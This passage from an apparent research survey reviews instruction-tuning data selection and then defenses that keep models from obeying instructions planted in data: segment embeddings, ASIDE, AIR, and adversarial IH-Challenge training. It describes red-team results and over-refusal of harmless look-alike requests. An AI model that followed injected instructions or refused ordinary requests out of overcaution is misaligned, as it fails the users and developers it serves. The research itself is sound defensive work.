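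Zhao and colleagues tested a much cruder rule, keeping the 1,000 Alpaca examples with the longest responses. They trained Llama-2-7B on these examples and had GPT-4 compare its answers, which averaged 225 tokens, with those of the same model trained on other datasets.

| Opponent's training data | Longest 1,000 wins | Tie | Longest 1,000 loses | Opponent's average answer (tokens) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
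| LIMA | 46.3% | 25.4% | 28.3% | 212 |
| AlpaGasus, top 1,000 | 67.7% | 16.5% | 15.8% | 100 |
| All of Alpaca | 72.4% | 12.4% | 15.2% | 86 |

A judge's bias towards length could explain part of the wins over AlpaGasus and Alpaca, but it is unlikely to explain the win over LIMA, because the LIMA model wrote answers of similar length. GPT-3.5 had graded most of these long examples 3.5, so AlpaGasus would have discarded them. The grades therefore did not reliably predict which examples the model would learn from.

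Choosing the longest examples doesn't always give the best results either. With Llama-2-13B, LIMA beat them by 44.3% to 36.2%. On another dataset, Evol-Instruct, the longest 1,000 examples beat the 1,000 that GPT-3.5 graded highest by only about 38% to 36%, averaged over five test sets.

### What pretraining already supplies

Zhou and colleagues explained LIMA's success with their superficial alignment hypothesis. On this view, a model gets its knowledge and abilities from pretraining, and SFT mostly teaches it the style and format to use with users. A thousand examples could be enough to teach that.

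An, Kim and Kim (2024), in *Revealing the Inherent Instructability of Pre-Trained Language Models*, fine-tuned models on responses without their instructions. In their method, Response Tuning, each training example contains only the marker that opens the assistant's turn and the response. The SFT loss therefore no longer conditions on the prompt $x$, so the model learns what responses look like without being given the instruction each one answers. At test time, it receives instructions in the usual way.

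They trained four base models this way on the responses from Alpaca, LIMA and Dolly, a set of 15,000 examples written by people. Human evaluators found 87% to 97% of the trained Llama-3.1-8B's answers acceptable, depending on the dataset, compared with 93% to 99% after ordinary SFT and about 5% for the untuned model. This is strong evidence that the base model could already interpret instructions, though responses often restate the request, so the training data still contained some clues about the missing prompts.

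Ordinary SFT still had an advantage. Evaluators called most direct comparisons a tie, but they preferred ordinary SFT more often than Response Tuning: 16% to 4% for Alpaca, 21% to 7% for Dolly, and 13% to 5% for LIMA. GPT-4, which had to pick a winner, chose ordinary SFT about 60% of the time. When An and colleagues read the cases that Response Tuning lost, they found that ordinary SFT often produced a format better suited to the instruction. Paired examples may therefore matter more for explicit constraints, such as a request for exactly three bullets, than for general helpfulness, but the experiment didn't include a constraint checker.

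### How the selection scores work

AlpaGasus uses a model to grade the quality of each example and keeps those with high scores. DEITA, a later method, trains a smaller model to do the grading cheaply, then adds examples one at a time, skipping any that are too similar to those already chosen.

Instruction-following difficulty, the perplexity ratio that PrefCleanBench also used, needs no grader. Suppose the prompt is "Name a primary color" and the response has two tokens, "Red" and a full stop. With the prompt, the model gives the two tokens probabilities of 0.4 and 0.625. Without it, "Red" is an unlikely way to begin and gets only 0.025, while the full stop still gets 0.625. Perplexity is the product of these probabilities raised to the power $-1/N$, where $N$ is the number of tokens:

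$$\text{ppl}(y\mid x) = (0.4 \times 0.625)^{-1/2} = 2, \qquad \text{ppl}(y) = (0.025 \times 0.625)^{-1/2} = 8$$

$$\text{IFD}(x,y) = \frac{2}{8} = 0.25$$

The prompt makes the response much easier to predict, so the model already knows how to use it, and the method would discard this example. It keeps examples with high scores, where the prompt helps less. (Some versions divide the logarithms of the perplexities instead, which gives 0.33 here.)

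A high score can also mean that the response is wrong. If an example pairs a prompt with the answer to a different question, the prompt won't help the model predict that answer, and the score will be close to 1. If a model has partly learned to follow "exactly three bullets", it will assign a fourth bullet a lower probability with the prompt than without it. This raises the score, so the method should slightly favor the faulty example.

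Gradient influence estimates whether training on an example would help with a target task. The gradient of the loss gives the direction in which the parameters would have to move to increase it, and training moves them the opposite way. If the training example $z$ has gradient $g_z$ and the target example $v$ has gradient $g_v$, a small step of size $\eta$ on $z$ changes the loss on $v$ by about $-\eta\, g_v \cdot g_z$. The step therefore helps when the two gradients point in similar directions. LESS, the best-known method of this type, first trains the model briefly on a small part of the data and saves several checkpoints. It then adds up the similarities:

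$$\text{Inf}(z,v) = \sum_i \eta_i \cos\big(g_v(\theta_i),\, \tilde{g}_z(\theta_i)\big)$$

Here $\theta_i$ and $\eta_i$ are the parameters and learning rate at checkpoint $i$, and $\tilde{g}_z$ is the gradient after the optimizer's usual adjustments. The cosine compares the gradients' directions and ignores their magnitudes. LESS reduces the gradients' dimension by random projection to save memory, but it still has to compute a gradient for every example at every checkpoint.

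Selecting by embedding similarity takes less compute. A network turns each example into a vector, and the method selects training examples whose vectors have a high cosine similarity to those of some sample queries. RDS+, a version by Ivison and colleagues, computes each vector with the model that the developer plans to train, as a weighted average of the last layer's output over the example's tokens. It then cycles through the queries, adding the most similar example not already chosen for that query, until the set is full. This prevents one query that resembles many examples from filling the whole set.

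Model-graded quality and difficulty don't depend on what the model is for. LESS and RDS+ need examples of the target task.

### Choosing from millions of examples

Most of these methods were first shown to work when choosing about 10,000 examples from a pool of 100,000 to 200,000. Ivison and colleagues tested whether they still worked with a far larger pool. They collected the datasets considered for Tülu 2, an open model family, without the usual downsampling, which gave 5.8 million examples. They also drew a pool of 200,000 from these. With each method, they selected 10,000 examples for each of seven tests and trained a separate Llama 2 7B model on each selection. Six of the tests cover knowledge, mathematics, reasoning, code and answering questions about a text. The seventh, AlpacaEval, is the only one with open-ended requests.

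| Method | Average, pool of 200,000 | Average, pool of 5.8 million | AlpacaEval, pool of 5.8 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| Balanced random choice | 42.2 | 41.1 | 29.0 |
| Highest perplexity | 34.2 | 30.4 | 2.5 |
| Difficulty score | 38.7 | 35.8 | 44.6 |
| LESS | 44.2 | not run | not run |
| Embedding similarity (GTR) | 42.1 | 46.4 | 43.8 |
| Embedding similarity (NV-Embed) | 42.7 | 41.6 | 10.9 |
| RDS+ | 46.4 | 50.5 | 53.5 |

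"Balanced" means the random choice draws equally from each source dataset. The difficulty score did worse than random choice on average, and the larger pool widened the gap. A larger pool contains more good examples, but also more odd ones that happen to get an extreme score. LESS needed too much compute to run on the larger pool.

Although its average was low, the difficulty score beat random choice by 15.6 points on AlpacaEval, which tests instruction following. The average was low mainly because the method did badly on tests such as SQuAD, where the model answers questions about a passage (46.6, against 78.0 for random choice). A developer who wanted a chat assistant would therefore rank the methods differently from one who wanted good scores on all seven tests.

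RDS+ beat random selection by a wide margin, but unlike random selection, it used queries drawn from the few-shot examples or development splits of the same seven tests. The result shows that a developer who knows the target tasks can find relevant training data in a large pool, but not that RDS+ can select good examples when the target is unknown.

Ivison and colleagues checked this by building one dataset for all seven tests and changing the source of the queries. One version used queries from Arena Hard, a set of difficult requests from chatbot users. The team selected 326,000 examples from the Tülu 2 pool for Llama 2 7B and 939,000 from the newer Tülu 3 pool for Llama 3.1 8B.

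| Selection | Tülu 2 pool, average | Tülu 2 pool, AlpacaEval | Tülu 3 pool, average | Tülu 3 pool, AlpacaEval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Balanced random choice | 47.5 | 43.2 | 74.7 | 72.4 |
| The Tülu developers' own mixture | 49.5 | 54.4 | 73.3 | 71.9 |
| RDS+, queries from the seven tests | 50.9 | 45.6 | 76.1 | 80.2 |
| RDS+, Arena Hard queries | 50.4 | 59.4 | 67.3 | 84.5 |

With the Tülu 2 pool, Arena Hard queries worked almost as well as queries from the tests themselves. With the Tülu 3 pool, their average score was 7.4 points below that of random selection, though they produced the highest AlpacaEval score with both pools. Choosing queries largely means choosing what the model should be good at. Queries from WildChat, a collection of ordinary chatbot conversations, gave an average score of 47.8 with the Tülu 2 pool, about the same as random selection.

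Counting the compute spent on selection, RDS+ became worth the extra cost only when it selected around 326,000 examples or more.

### Selection against random choice on IFEval

Xia, Yu and colleagues (2024) included IFEval in their tests in *Rethinking Data Selection at Scale*, so their results show how data selection affects a model's ability to follow explicit constraints. They compared six selection methods with five random draws, each time choosing 10,000 examples from either OpenHermes 2.5, which has about a million, or the 440,000 English conversations in WildChat. They trained Qwen2-7B and Llama3-8B on each selection.

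SelectIT has the model rate each example and checks how consistent its ratings are. The cross-entropy method keeps the examples the model predicts worst. DiverseEvol repeatedly adds the examples furthest from those already chosen. ZIP selects examples that make the set hard to compress, which limits repetition. The table gives strict IFEval scores.

| Method | OpenHermes, Qwen | OpenHermes, Llama | WildChat, Qwen | WildChat, Llama |
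|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random, average of five | 36.1 | 42.6 | 39.8 | 42.0 |
| Random, lowest to highest | 33.3–38.1 | 39.2–44.6 | 37.3–41.8 | 39.4–44.2 |
| LESS | 32.2 | 38.1 | 38.8 | 40.9 |
| Difficulty score | 33.3 | 43.1 | 36.2 | 40.3 |
| SelectIT | 35.9 | 38.5 | 37.0 | 40.1 |
| Cross-entropy | 37.3 | 32.9 | 42.5 | 45.1 |
| DiverseEvol | 40.9 | 44.0 | 41.0 | 47.9 |
| ZIP | 37.2 | 43.8 | 40.1 | 45.1 |

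Scores from different random subsets differed by about 4 to 5 points, so a study that compares its method with only one random subset can easily report a gain that is due to chance. LESS, the difficulty score and SelectIT fell below the random average in 11 of 12 comparisons. LESS was at a disadvantage because the team gave it 1,000 random examples as its target, so it had nothing specific to select for.

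On IFEval, the two methods that aim for variety, DiverseEvol and ZIP, beat the random average in all eight comparisons, by 2.4 points on average. The evidence is modest because many of these scores lie within the range of the random draws. Still, Xia and colleagues' conclusion that random selection is almost all a developer needs is a little too strong for IFEval. They found no significant difference for any method, but their test pooled benchmarks whose typical scores range from the thirties to the eighties, so it would probably miss a gain of a few points.

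The methods were also slow. DiverseEvol took five to seven days on eight A100 processors, and ZIP took about a week to select 50,000 examples. As a faster alternative, the team grouped the examples by topic and picked from each group by length. Selecting from OpenHermes this way gave Llama a score of 48.4, higher than any other method, but improved Qwen's score only slightly (37.9).

The results also count against the idea that a small dataset is enough to teach models to follow explicit constraints. After training on all of OpenHermes, Qwen scored 40.9 and Llama scored 46.4, around 4 to 5 points above their averages with random subsets of 10,000 examples. The full dataset is about a hundred times larger, so for some developers the gain would not justify the extra training.

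Diddee and Ippolito ran a wider comparison on smaller datasets. They trained the original LLaMA-7B on 1,000, 5,000 and 10,000 examples selected from four sources by model grades, difficulty, length or DEITA. On AlpacaEval, only DEITA consistently beat random selection. The ranking of methods also changed with the number of examples. On Dolly, the difficulty score was the best method with 5,000 examples and the worst with 10,000, so a small pilot run could mislead a developer who plans to train on more data.

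The best method often differed between the two instruction-following tests. AlpacaEval win rates and IFEval accuracy correlated weakly at 1,000 examples, and the correlation was close to negative at 10,000. Selection could also cost more than it saved. Scoring Alpaca by difficulty cost about $111 in processor rental, while training on the whole dataset cost about $16.

The scores are still somewhat useful. When Diddee and Ippolito drew random examples only from those that no method had chosen, the models trained on them usually did worse than all the others. An ordinary random sample probably does well because it includes some of the examples the methods favor and a variety of others.

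### Comparing whole mixtures

Developers often have to choose between complete datasets. In *Fixing It in Post*, Djuhera, Kadhe and colleagues (2025) trained the same base models with the same settings on three public SFT mixtures: Tulu, SmolTalk and Orca-AgentInstruct (here called Orca). Tulu has 940,000 examples and focuses on mathematics, code and factual questions. SmolTalk has about 1.04 million, mostly multi-turn conversations. The team then built its own mixture, TuluTalk, from the better examples in Tulu and SmolTalk. The table shows IFEval scores.

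| SFT data | Llama-3.1-8B | SmolLM2-1.7B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 12.5 | 23.9 |
| Orca | 57.7 | 35.2 |
| SmolTalk | 74.5 | 56.8 |
| Tulu | 74.1 | 60.3 |
| TuluTalk | 74.8 | 60.9 |

Switching between Orca and any of the other mixtures changed each model's score by at least 16 points. The smaller model trained on TuluTalk beat the larger one trained on Orca. When trained on the same mixture, the two base models, which also differ in size and pretraining data, scored 14 to 23 points apart.

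TuluTalk's lead over Tulu is less than a point for both models, well within the margin of error. Its main advantage is that it has 14% fewer examples than Tulu and 23% fewer than SmolTalk. In this case, curation reduced training compute without improving instruction following much.

Strict quality filtering caused problems here, as it did in the same group's work on preference data. The team first tried its recipe on a tenth of the data. A Llama model graded every prompt and response, and the filter kept only excellent prompts with high-scoring responses. Llama scored 64.4 on IFEval after training on the remaining 80,000 examples, compared with 66.0 and 65.7 after training on random-like samples of 100,000 from Tulu and SmolTalk that preserved each dataset's mix. The filter had cut requests for information to 12% of the data, from 25% in Tulu and 20% in SmolTalk.

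Djuhera and colleagues then added back 3,000 slightly weaker examples from the depleted categories. This raised SmolLM2's score from 49.2 to 52.5 but lowered Llama's from 64.4 to 63.9. These results give only mixed support for restoring the balance of tasks, though the approach is sensible.

### What diversity adds

Zhang, Wang and Charton (2025), in *Diversification Catalyzes Language Models’ Instruction Generalization To Unseen Semantics*, isolated the effect of diversity with an artificial task. Each instruction is a rule for replacing one string with another, so the rule "aa becomes bac" turns "caaba" into "cbacba". They trained small transformers from scratch on a million examples each and varied only the number of different rules. Each rule therefore appeared 2,000 times when there were 500 rules and ten times when there were 100,000.

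Models trained on fewer than 300 rules failed on new rules, however many examples they saw of each, while models trained on more than 1,000 succeeded. The range of rules also mattered. When every training rule involved long, repetitive strings, the models had trouble with simpler ones unless the training set covered many different rules. The thresholds of 300 and 1,000 are specific to this task and aren't targets for real datasets, but the experiment shows that more examples of the same instructions can't replace new instructions.

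Zhang and colleagues also ran a more realistic test with Mistral-7B. They began with UltraInteract, a dataset of mathematics, code and logic problems, and replaced some of its examples with general instructions from OpenOrca or Alpaca, keeping the total fixed. They replaced 10,000 examples in the smallest set and 20,000 in the others. The table shows IFEval scores.

| Total examples | UltraInteract only | Part OpenOrca | Part Alpaca |
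|---|---|---|---|
| 20,000 | 25.3 | 43.9 | 36.4 |
| 40,000 | 24.0 | 46.3 | 37.1 |
| 60,000 | 22.0 | 46.7 | 31.9 |
| 80,000 | 24.7 | 42.3 | 33.0 |

Quadrupling the mathematics and code data did not improve instruction following, but replacing some of it with general instructions raised the IFEval score by 8 to 25 points. This is one of the largest effects of data on IFEval with the model held fixed. However, general instructions are closer to IFEval's prompts than mathematics problems are, so the gain comes from relevance as well as variety. It is similarly unclear how much of InstructGPT's advantage over models trained on FLAN and T0 comes from each.

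### Training on altered instructions

Noisy instructions seem to do less harm than one might expect. In *Fine-Tuning on Noisy Instructions*, Alajrami, Tan and Aletras (2025) combined three datasets into about 123,000 examples and damaged the instructions in 0% to 100% of them. They deleted common words such as "the", or shuffled, deleted, replaced, inserted or misspelled about a quarter of the words. They didn't change the input text or the responses.

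Damaging every instruction raised Llama-3.1-70B's accuracy on MMLU, a test of knowledge, from 78.1% to 78.6% with clean test prompts and from 71.4% to 72.8% with fully altered ones. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, the same model's accuracy fell from 82.3% to 82.0%, and Qwen-2.5-7B's fell from 80.6% to 80.0%.

The largest gain looks unreliable. On the reasoning test BBH, Llama-3.1-8B scored 63.0% after training on clean instructions and 66.2% when all of them were damaged. With 25%, 50% and 75% of the instructions damaged, it scored 66.0%, 62.7% and 62.9%. A real benefit from noise would probably not disappear at 50% and return at 100%, so some of these differences are likely to be variation between runs.

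Alajrami and colleagues suggest that the noise works as regularization, which keeps the model from relying on exact wording. That may be right, but there is a simpler explanation for why damaged instructions do so little harm. The SFT loss counts only response tokens, so the model never learns to write the damaged text, and it can often work out the task from the input. Response Tuning removed the instructions altogether and still produced a usable assistant.

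None of the three benchmarks tests instruction following. A multiple-choice question makes the task obvious even if the instruction is garbled, but deleting one word can remove a constraint. If a random deletion removes "three" from the training prompt "summarize this in three bullets", the response will still have three bullets, but nothing in the example will show the model that the user asked for that number. Alajrami and colleagues saw a similar problem at test time, when their model tended to fail if a key word was missing or replaced. These results give developers a reason not to spend much effort correcting typos in prompts, but they don't show that developers can ignore missing constraints or wrong responses.

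### What quality scores predict

Han and Huang (2026), in *What Makes Good Instruction-Tuning Data?*, asked whether difficult examples are also useful for teaching a model. They measured how much an example helps when it appears in the prompt just before a related task. If the related task's difficulty score falls from 0.8 to 0.6, for instance, the example has an influence of 0.2. They ranked the examples in two datasets by difficulty and by influence, then compared the rankings.

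In two instruction datasets, the hardest examples were mostly different from the most helpful ones, measured by their influence. On a version of Alpaca with responses from GPT-4, the top tenth by difficulty and the top tenth by influence shared 10.1% of their examples, as two unrelated rankings would. On WizardLM, a dataset of more complex instructions, they shared 14.4%. Over the full lists, the rank correlation was 0.39 for Alpaca and 0.26 for WizardLM. The abstract describes the relation as negative, but these figures are positive.

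Training on the most influential examples brought little advantage over training on the hardest. Han and Huang selected 10% of each dataset, with a rule against near-duplicates, and compared the resulting models with ones trained on the full dataset. On their scale, 1 means equal to the full dataset and 2 means winning every comparison. Across two models and two datasets, their influence-based method scored between 1.17 and 1.31, and selecting by difficulty scored between 1.19 and 1.29. The main comparison has no random subset, so some of the gain over the full dataset may be unrelated to either influence or difficulty.

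Necula, Gvadzabia and Serrano (2026), in *"High-Quality" Data for Early-Stage Instruction Tuning*, compared four simpler measures of each example: its total length, the length of the response divided by the length of the prompt, how rare the words in the response are, and how similar in meaning the prompt and response are. For each measure, they sorted the data into low, middle and high groups with equal numbers of tokens and trained a separate model on each group. With two base models and two datasets, this took 48 runs, with one seed per configuration.

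The ratio of response length to prompt length was the most consistent predictor. In all four settings, the high-ratio group reached a lower perplexity on held-out examples than the other groups. The groups differed much less clearly in a judge model's scores. Necula and colleagues relied on perplexity partly because a study of 12 base models, covered in a later section, had found it informative about SFT results.

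Much of the apparent value of similarity in meaning between prompt and response came from its overlap with the length ratio. On FLAN, the group with medium similarity did better than the group with high similarity, but it also contained about half of the examples with the highest length ratios. When the team removed those examples and sorted the rest again, the medium group lost its advantage. Removing the examples with the most similar prompts and responses hardly changed the results for the length ratio.

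The length ratio may measure the amount of training more than the quality of the data. The groups had the same total number of tokens, but the model learns mainly from response tokens, and the group with the highest ratios had more of them. Equalizing the number of response tokens would separate the two explanations. Necula and colleagues also warn against using any single measure as a universal filter, since the length ratio penalizes short, correct answers. A 3,000-token report with a 60-token summary has a ratio of 0.02, while a 20-token request for a 600-token story has a ratio of 30. Keeping only the top third of a dataset by this measure would probably remove almost every short summary of a long report.

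## Instruction priority: architecture changes and training data on the same problem

Researchers have tried both new architectures and new training data on the problem of instruction priority, and a few have tested the two together. The problem arises because a prompt often combines text from several sources. Suppose a user pastes in a report and asks for a summary in three bullets, but the report contains the sentence "Present your findings as a single paragraph." That sentence is part of the text to summarize, so a model that obeys it has followed the wrong instruction.

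The instruction hierarchy settles such cases by ranking the sources. At OpenAI, Guo, Ceron Uribe and colleagues (2026), in *IH-Challenge*, put the system message first, then the developer's message, then the user's, and text from tools last. Their rule starts with every possible response and narrows the set one source at a time. If $A_{i-1}$ is the set that the higher-ranked sources still allow, and $C_i$ is the set that satisfies source $i$, then

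$$A_i = \begin{cases} A_{i-1} & \text{if no response is in both sets} \\ A_{i-1} \cap C_i & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

Suppose the system message limits answers to 50 words and the user asks for three bullets. Some responses do both, so both requests count. If a tool result then contains an instruction to write a single paragraph, none of those responses can follow it, so the formula drops it. Taken literally, the formula would drop all of a source's requests if even one conflicted, so it makes more sense to apply it to one request at a time.

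Released models differ a lot in how well they follow such a ranking. *How Language Models Choose Sides*, by Balp-Straffon, Hsu and colleagues, tested eight models on 41 pairs of conflicting constraints that a program can check. Some models gave priority to the system message, some treated it almost the same as the user's message, and others followed it less often than a control condition predicted.

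### Three ways to mark the source of a token

A standard transformer gives a token the same embedding wherever it appears, so the word "present" starts out identical in the user's request and in the pasted report. The model also receives each token's position, but position doesn't show who wrote the text, so the later layers have to infer that from context. Developers usually put delimiters around each block to help, but then only a few tokens carry the information, and Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Instructional Segment Embedding*, argue that the signal is likely to fade in a long text.

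Their architecture marks every token instead. It adds a learned vector that depends on the segment the token belongs to:

$$e_m = E^{\text{Tok}}[x_m] + E^{\text{Seg}}[h_m]$$

Here $x_m$ is the $m$-th token and $h_m$ is its segment, which can be system, user, data or the model's own output. The model learns the four segment vectors during SFT. They add only 16,384 parameters to an 8-billion-parameter model with 4,096-dimensional embeddings.

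ASIDE, from Zverev, Kortukov and colleagues (2025), in *ASIDE*, adds no parameters at all. It leaves the embeddings of instructions as they are and rotates those of data by 90 degrees, two coordinates at a time:

$$(a, b) \mapsto (-b, a)$$

If a token's embedding were $(3, 1, -2, 4)$, the same token in the pasted report would get $(-1, 3, -4, -2)$. The two vectors have the same length, $\sqrt{30}$, and are at right angles because their dot product is $-3 + 3 + 8 - 8 = 0$. The same rotation applies to all data tokens, so the distances and angles between them don't change, and what the model has learned about how words relate should still be useful. Adding a small offset such as $(0.1, -0.2, 0, 0.1)$ would instead give $(3.1, 0.8, -2, 4.1)$, which points in almost the original direction, although training can make an offset larger. With Qwen3-8B, the team tried eight angles from 22.5 to 180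 degrees, and 90 degrees separated instructions from data best.

Both methods act only at the input. Kariyappa and Suh (2025), in *Stronger Enforcement of Instruction Hierarchy via Augmented Intermediate Representations*, suspected that the signal weakens as it passes through the layers, so their method, AIR, adds a fresh one at each layer:

$$x'_{ij} = x_{ij} + S_j[k_i]$$

$x_{ij}$ is the internal vector for token $i$ at layer $j$, $k_i$ is the token's privilege level, and $S_j$ is a small table of learned vectors for that layer. Llama-3.1-8B has 32 layers, and AIR adds a learned vector at each one and once more after the last. With three privilege levels, it needs $33 \times 3 \times 4096 \approx 400{,}000$ parameters, or 0.005% of the model. Kariyappa and Suh compare adding privilege information at every layer to the handling of position information, which early transformers added at the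 input and many later ones build into the attention of every layer.

All three methods rely on the surrounding software to label each piece of text by source. An email program can do this easily, since it fetched the emails itself. This is harder for a general chatbot when a user pastes a report into the same box as the request.

### ASIDE with the training data fixed

Zverev and colleagues kept the data fixed and varied only the architecture. They took six base models with 7 to 13 billion parameters and fine-tuned three versions of each: a standard one, one with segment embeddings and one with ASIDE. Every version trained on the same 51,800 instruction examples for three passes. For each version, the team searched the same grid of learning rates, batch sizes and warm-up settings and kept the run with the lowest validation loss. The standard version had help from special tokens around each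 block and a prompt that explained which part was which. The team added no examples of conflicts to the training data, so no version was trained for the test.

The main test, SEP, has 9,160 pairs of an instruction and a text. The researchers add an unrelated request with an easily checked answer to the instruction in one prompt and to the text in another. A good model carries out the request only when it is in the instruction. Suppose a model carries out the request in the instruction for 60 of 100 pairs, and for 42 of those 60 it also ignores the request in the text. Its utility is 60% and its separation score is $42/60 = 70\%$.

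The table shows separation scores for four of the six models, and their win rates on AlpacaEval as a measure of general response quality.

| Base model | Separation: standard | Separation: segment embeddings | Separation: ASIDE | AlpacaEval: standard | AlpacaEval: segment embeddings | AlpacaEval: ASIDE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 68.7 | 68.5 | 81.0 | 80.3 | 83.3 | 78.2 |
| Llama 2 13B | 67.3 | 62.2 | 80.9 | 81.3 | 84.3 | 83.4 |
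| Qwen2.5 7B | 41.8 | 41.9 | 64.1 | 85.3 | 89.1 | 83.9 |
| Qwen3 8B | 45.3 | 34.7 | 71.4 | 76.3 | 84.0 | 76.1 |

ASIDE raised separation by 12.3 to 44.1 points over the standard version in all six models. General response quality barely changed, with AlpacaEval differences between −2.7 and +2.1 points, close to what chance would produce. Since the examples and the tuning were the same, this is strong evidence that the architecture change alone improved separation.

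The largest gain is less impressive than it looks, though, because it came from Mistral 7B, whose utility fell from 45.0% to 25.3%. This means the model ignored many more of the legitimate requests in its instructions. Zverev and colleagues attribute the drop to a brittle test, because Mistral's AlpacaEval score rose slightly. They may be right, but the drop is still a concern for developers who want better instruction following, and utility also fell by 7.3 points on Llama 3.1 8B. The results for Qwen3 8B support the method better. Its utility rose from 58.9% to 66.3%, and the share of all prompts that it handled correctly in both positions rose from 27% to 47%.

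Segment embeddings did not consistently improve separation, but they raised the AlpacaEval scores of all six models by 2.0 to 7.7 points. Wu and colleagues also found AlpacaEval gains of up to 4.1 points with some training sets, so the embeddings may really improve general responses. The models may also have scored higher because they wrote longer answers, since both teams used the original AlpacaEval, which doesn't correct for length.

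To find out why the rotation worked better, Zverev's team trained a simple classifier to tell instruction tokens from data tokens by their internal vectors. At the input, the classifier was perfect for both new architectures. In later layers, its accuracy fell to about the level of the standard model with segment embeddings but stayed higher with ASIDE. In another experiment, they gave the unrelated request in the text the embeddings of an instruction in a trained ASIDE model. The model then carried out the request almost twice as often, although the words were the same. This shows that the rotation affects which requests the model carries out.

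ASIDE distinguishes only two roles, however, and a hierarchy needs more. When the unwanted instruction was in a document, average failure rates fell on all four of the team's benchmarks, from 14.7% to 4.9% on one. The gains were smaller when a user's message conflicted with the system message, with no improvement on one of those four benchmarks. For these tests, the team embedded the user's message as data, even though the model should obey it unless it conflicts with a higher-priority instruction. Zverev and colleagues suggest that more rotations could mark more levels, but they leave this for later work.

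### Why the results for segment embeddings differ

Wu and colleagues had reported much better results for segment embeddings than Zverev's team found. One of Wu's tests uses 208 prompts, each with an instruction planted in the data, in four variants. With Llama-2-13B and ordinary training data, segment embeddings raised the average rate at which the model ignored the planted instruction from 50.6% to 66.4%. On a second benchmark, which covers several kinds of conflict, the average gain reached 18.7 points.

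Zverev's team repeated the first test with the same base model and measured 54.7% for the standard version and 55.8% for the one with segment embeddings. Separating the hardest of the four variants from the other three shows where the results differ.

| Llama-2-13B, planted instruction ignored (%) | Delimiters only | Segment embeddings |
|---|---|---|
| Three easier variants, Wu and colleagues | 65.1 | 75.0 |
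| Three easier variants, Zverev and colleagues | 71.8 | 73.9 |
| Hardest variant, Wu and colleagues | 7.2 | 40.4 |
| Hardest variant, Zverev and colleagues | about 3 | about 1 |

On the three easier variants, segment embeddings scored about the same in both studies, and the gain shrank mainly because Zverev's team had a stronger baseline. On the hardest variant, a 33-point gain disappeared. The teams used different prompt templates and versions of the training responses, and either difference could matter. Developers can't count on an effect that depends so much on these details.

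### Training on conflicts

The data approach trains the model on conflicting instructions without changing its architecture. Each task in Guo and colleagues' IH-Challenge pairs a simple high-priority instruction, such as including a certain word or returning valid JSON, with a program that checks the response. During training, a second model writes a conflicting lower-priority message and keeps revising it to make the model being trained fail the check. The result of the program's check is the reward for reinforcement learning. The team kept the tasks easy so that a failure would reflect wrong priorities rather than a lack of ability.

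This training raised GPT-5-Mini's average score across 16 benchmarks from 84.1% to 94.1%. The gains extended well beyond the training tasks. The score rose from 92% to 96% on a version of IFEval that puts the constraints in the system message, and from 84% to 95% on conversations where system and user instructions conflict. It stayed at 86% on conflicts between system and developer instructions.

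The ten-point difference reflects more than the training data. The baseline is GPT-5-Mini without this extra training, so the comparison combines the effects of new examples, rewards computed by a program, more training and an adaptive opponent. Both models have the same architecture.

Models trained on conflicting instructions can learn to refuse anything that looks suspicious, which is called over-refusal or over-defense. IH-Challenge therefore includes harmless requests that resemble forbidden ones, such as a question about a password that the system message has declared non-confidential. In a side experiment that isolates the choice of data more closely, the team also trained a version without these tasks. Higher is better in every column.

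| Training tasks | Handles conflicts | Avoids needless refusal | Safety | Helpfulness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 94.1 | 95.0 | 95.7 | 77.3 |
| Without the harmless look-alikes | 95.7 | 83.1 | 97.4 | 61.3 |

The model trained without the look-alikes scored best on conflicts but was much less useful, so a developer who measured only resistance to conflicts would have picked the wrong dataset. Even the full dataset made the model somewhat worse at ordinary chat. Its win rate against an older OpenAI model fell from 71% to 66%, and a score for user preferences fell from 46% to 40%, though science and mathematics scores held steady.

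Guo's team also tested the model against opponents who could adapt. They recruited 127 people, paid them bonuses for success and let them refine their attempts. Participants succeeded on 36.2% of tasks against the original GPT-5-Mini and 11.7% against the trained one, though they made more attempts per task against the trained model. The team then trained another model to find failures, and that model's success rate kept rising as its training continued. A high score on a fixed benchmark therefore overstates how well the model would resist a determined opponent.

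### Conflicts between two goals

Another way to improve the data is to add a kind of conflict it lacks. *Improving Instruction Hierarchy by Learning from Goal-Goal Conflicts* (Chen, Kariyappa and colleagues, 2026) divides each task into goals and constraints. In "Summarize this paper in exactly three bullets", the summary is the goal and the number of bullets is a constraint. Two instructions can then clash constraint against constraint, constraint against goal, or goal against goal. The team found no goal-goal conflicts in IH-Challenge or in HieraSuite, a similar training set from NVIDIA.

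They made 9,544 of them by pairing instructions that process text. For instance, the system message might be "Reverse the word order of the user's message" and the user's message "Put the system message in capitals". The right response treats the user's message purely as text and returns "capitals in message system the Put". The wrong one is the system message in capitals. If $T_s$ and $T_u$ are the two operations, $s$ is the system message and $u$ the user's message, the preference pair is

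$$y_c = T_s(u), \qquad y_r = T_u(s)$$

A short program computes both responses, so no one has to judge which is better, and the kind of label noise found in Anthropic-HH shouldn't arise. The team trained two models on these pairs with DPO.

Conflict resistance is a model's performance with a conflict present divided by its performance on the same task without one. Averaged over four benchmarks with tasks unlike the training pairs, it rose by 34.3 points for Qwen3.5-9B and by 19.4 points for Gemma4-12B-it. Average performance on eight benchmarks without conflicts rose by 1.7 points for Qwen3.5-9B and fell by 1.1 points for Gemma4-12B-it. The gains in conflict resistance appeared in all ten test categories for both models. It is rather surprising that such artificial exercises would help a model ignore a stray request in a product description.

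Chen and colleagues also trained on 6,306 HieraSuite pairs with the other two kinds of conflict. Adding the goal-goal pairs raised conflict resistance by a further 18.0 points for Qwen and 10.5 for Gemma. They conclude that goal-goal pairs provide something the other kinds lack. That is plausible, but the combined set had 15,850 pairs, about two and a half times as many, and they didn't run a control that added the same number of ordinary conflict pairs instead.

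Conflict resistance also needs careful reading because it is the score with a conflict divided by the score without one. A model that scores 60% with a conflict and 80% without has a resistance of 75%. If the second score dropped to 70%, resistance would rise to 86% even though the model handled conflicts no better. Scores on conflict-free benchmarks changed little, which suggests that such drops explain little of the average gain. In a few cases, resistance went above 100%, meaning the model did better with a conflict than without. Chen and colleagues call this over-defense and suggest mixing in examples without conflicts, which their training set lacks.

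They didn't test their models against an opponent who adapts to them, so we don't know whether the gains would hold against one. Their results are more informative about accidental conflicts, like the sentence in the pasted report, than about deliberate ones.

Reasoning models need similar data. *Beyond Oracle* (Huang, Chang and colleagues, 2025) also builds program checks into synthetic conflicts so that training doesn't depend on a stronger model's example answers.

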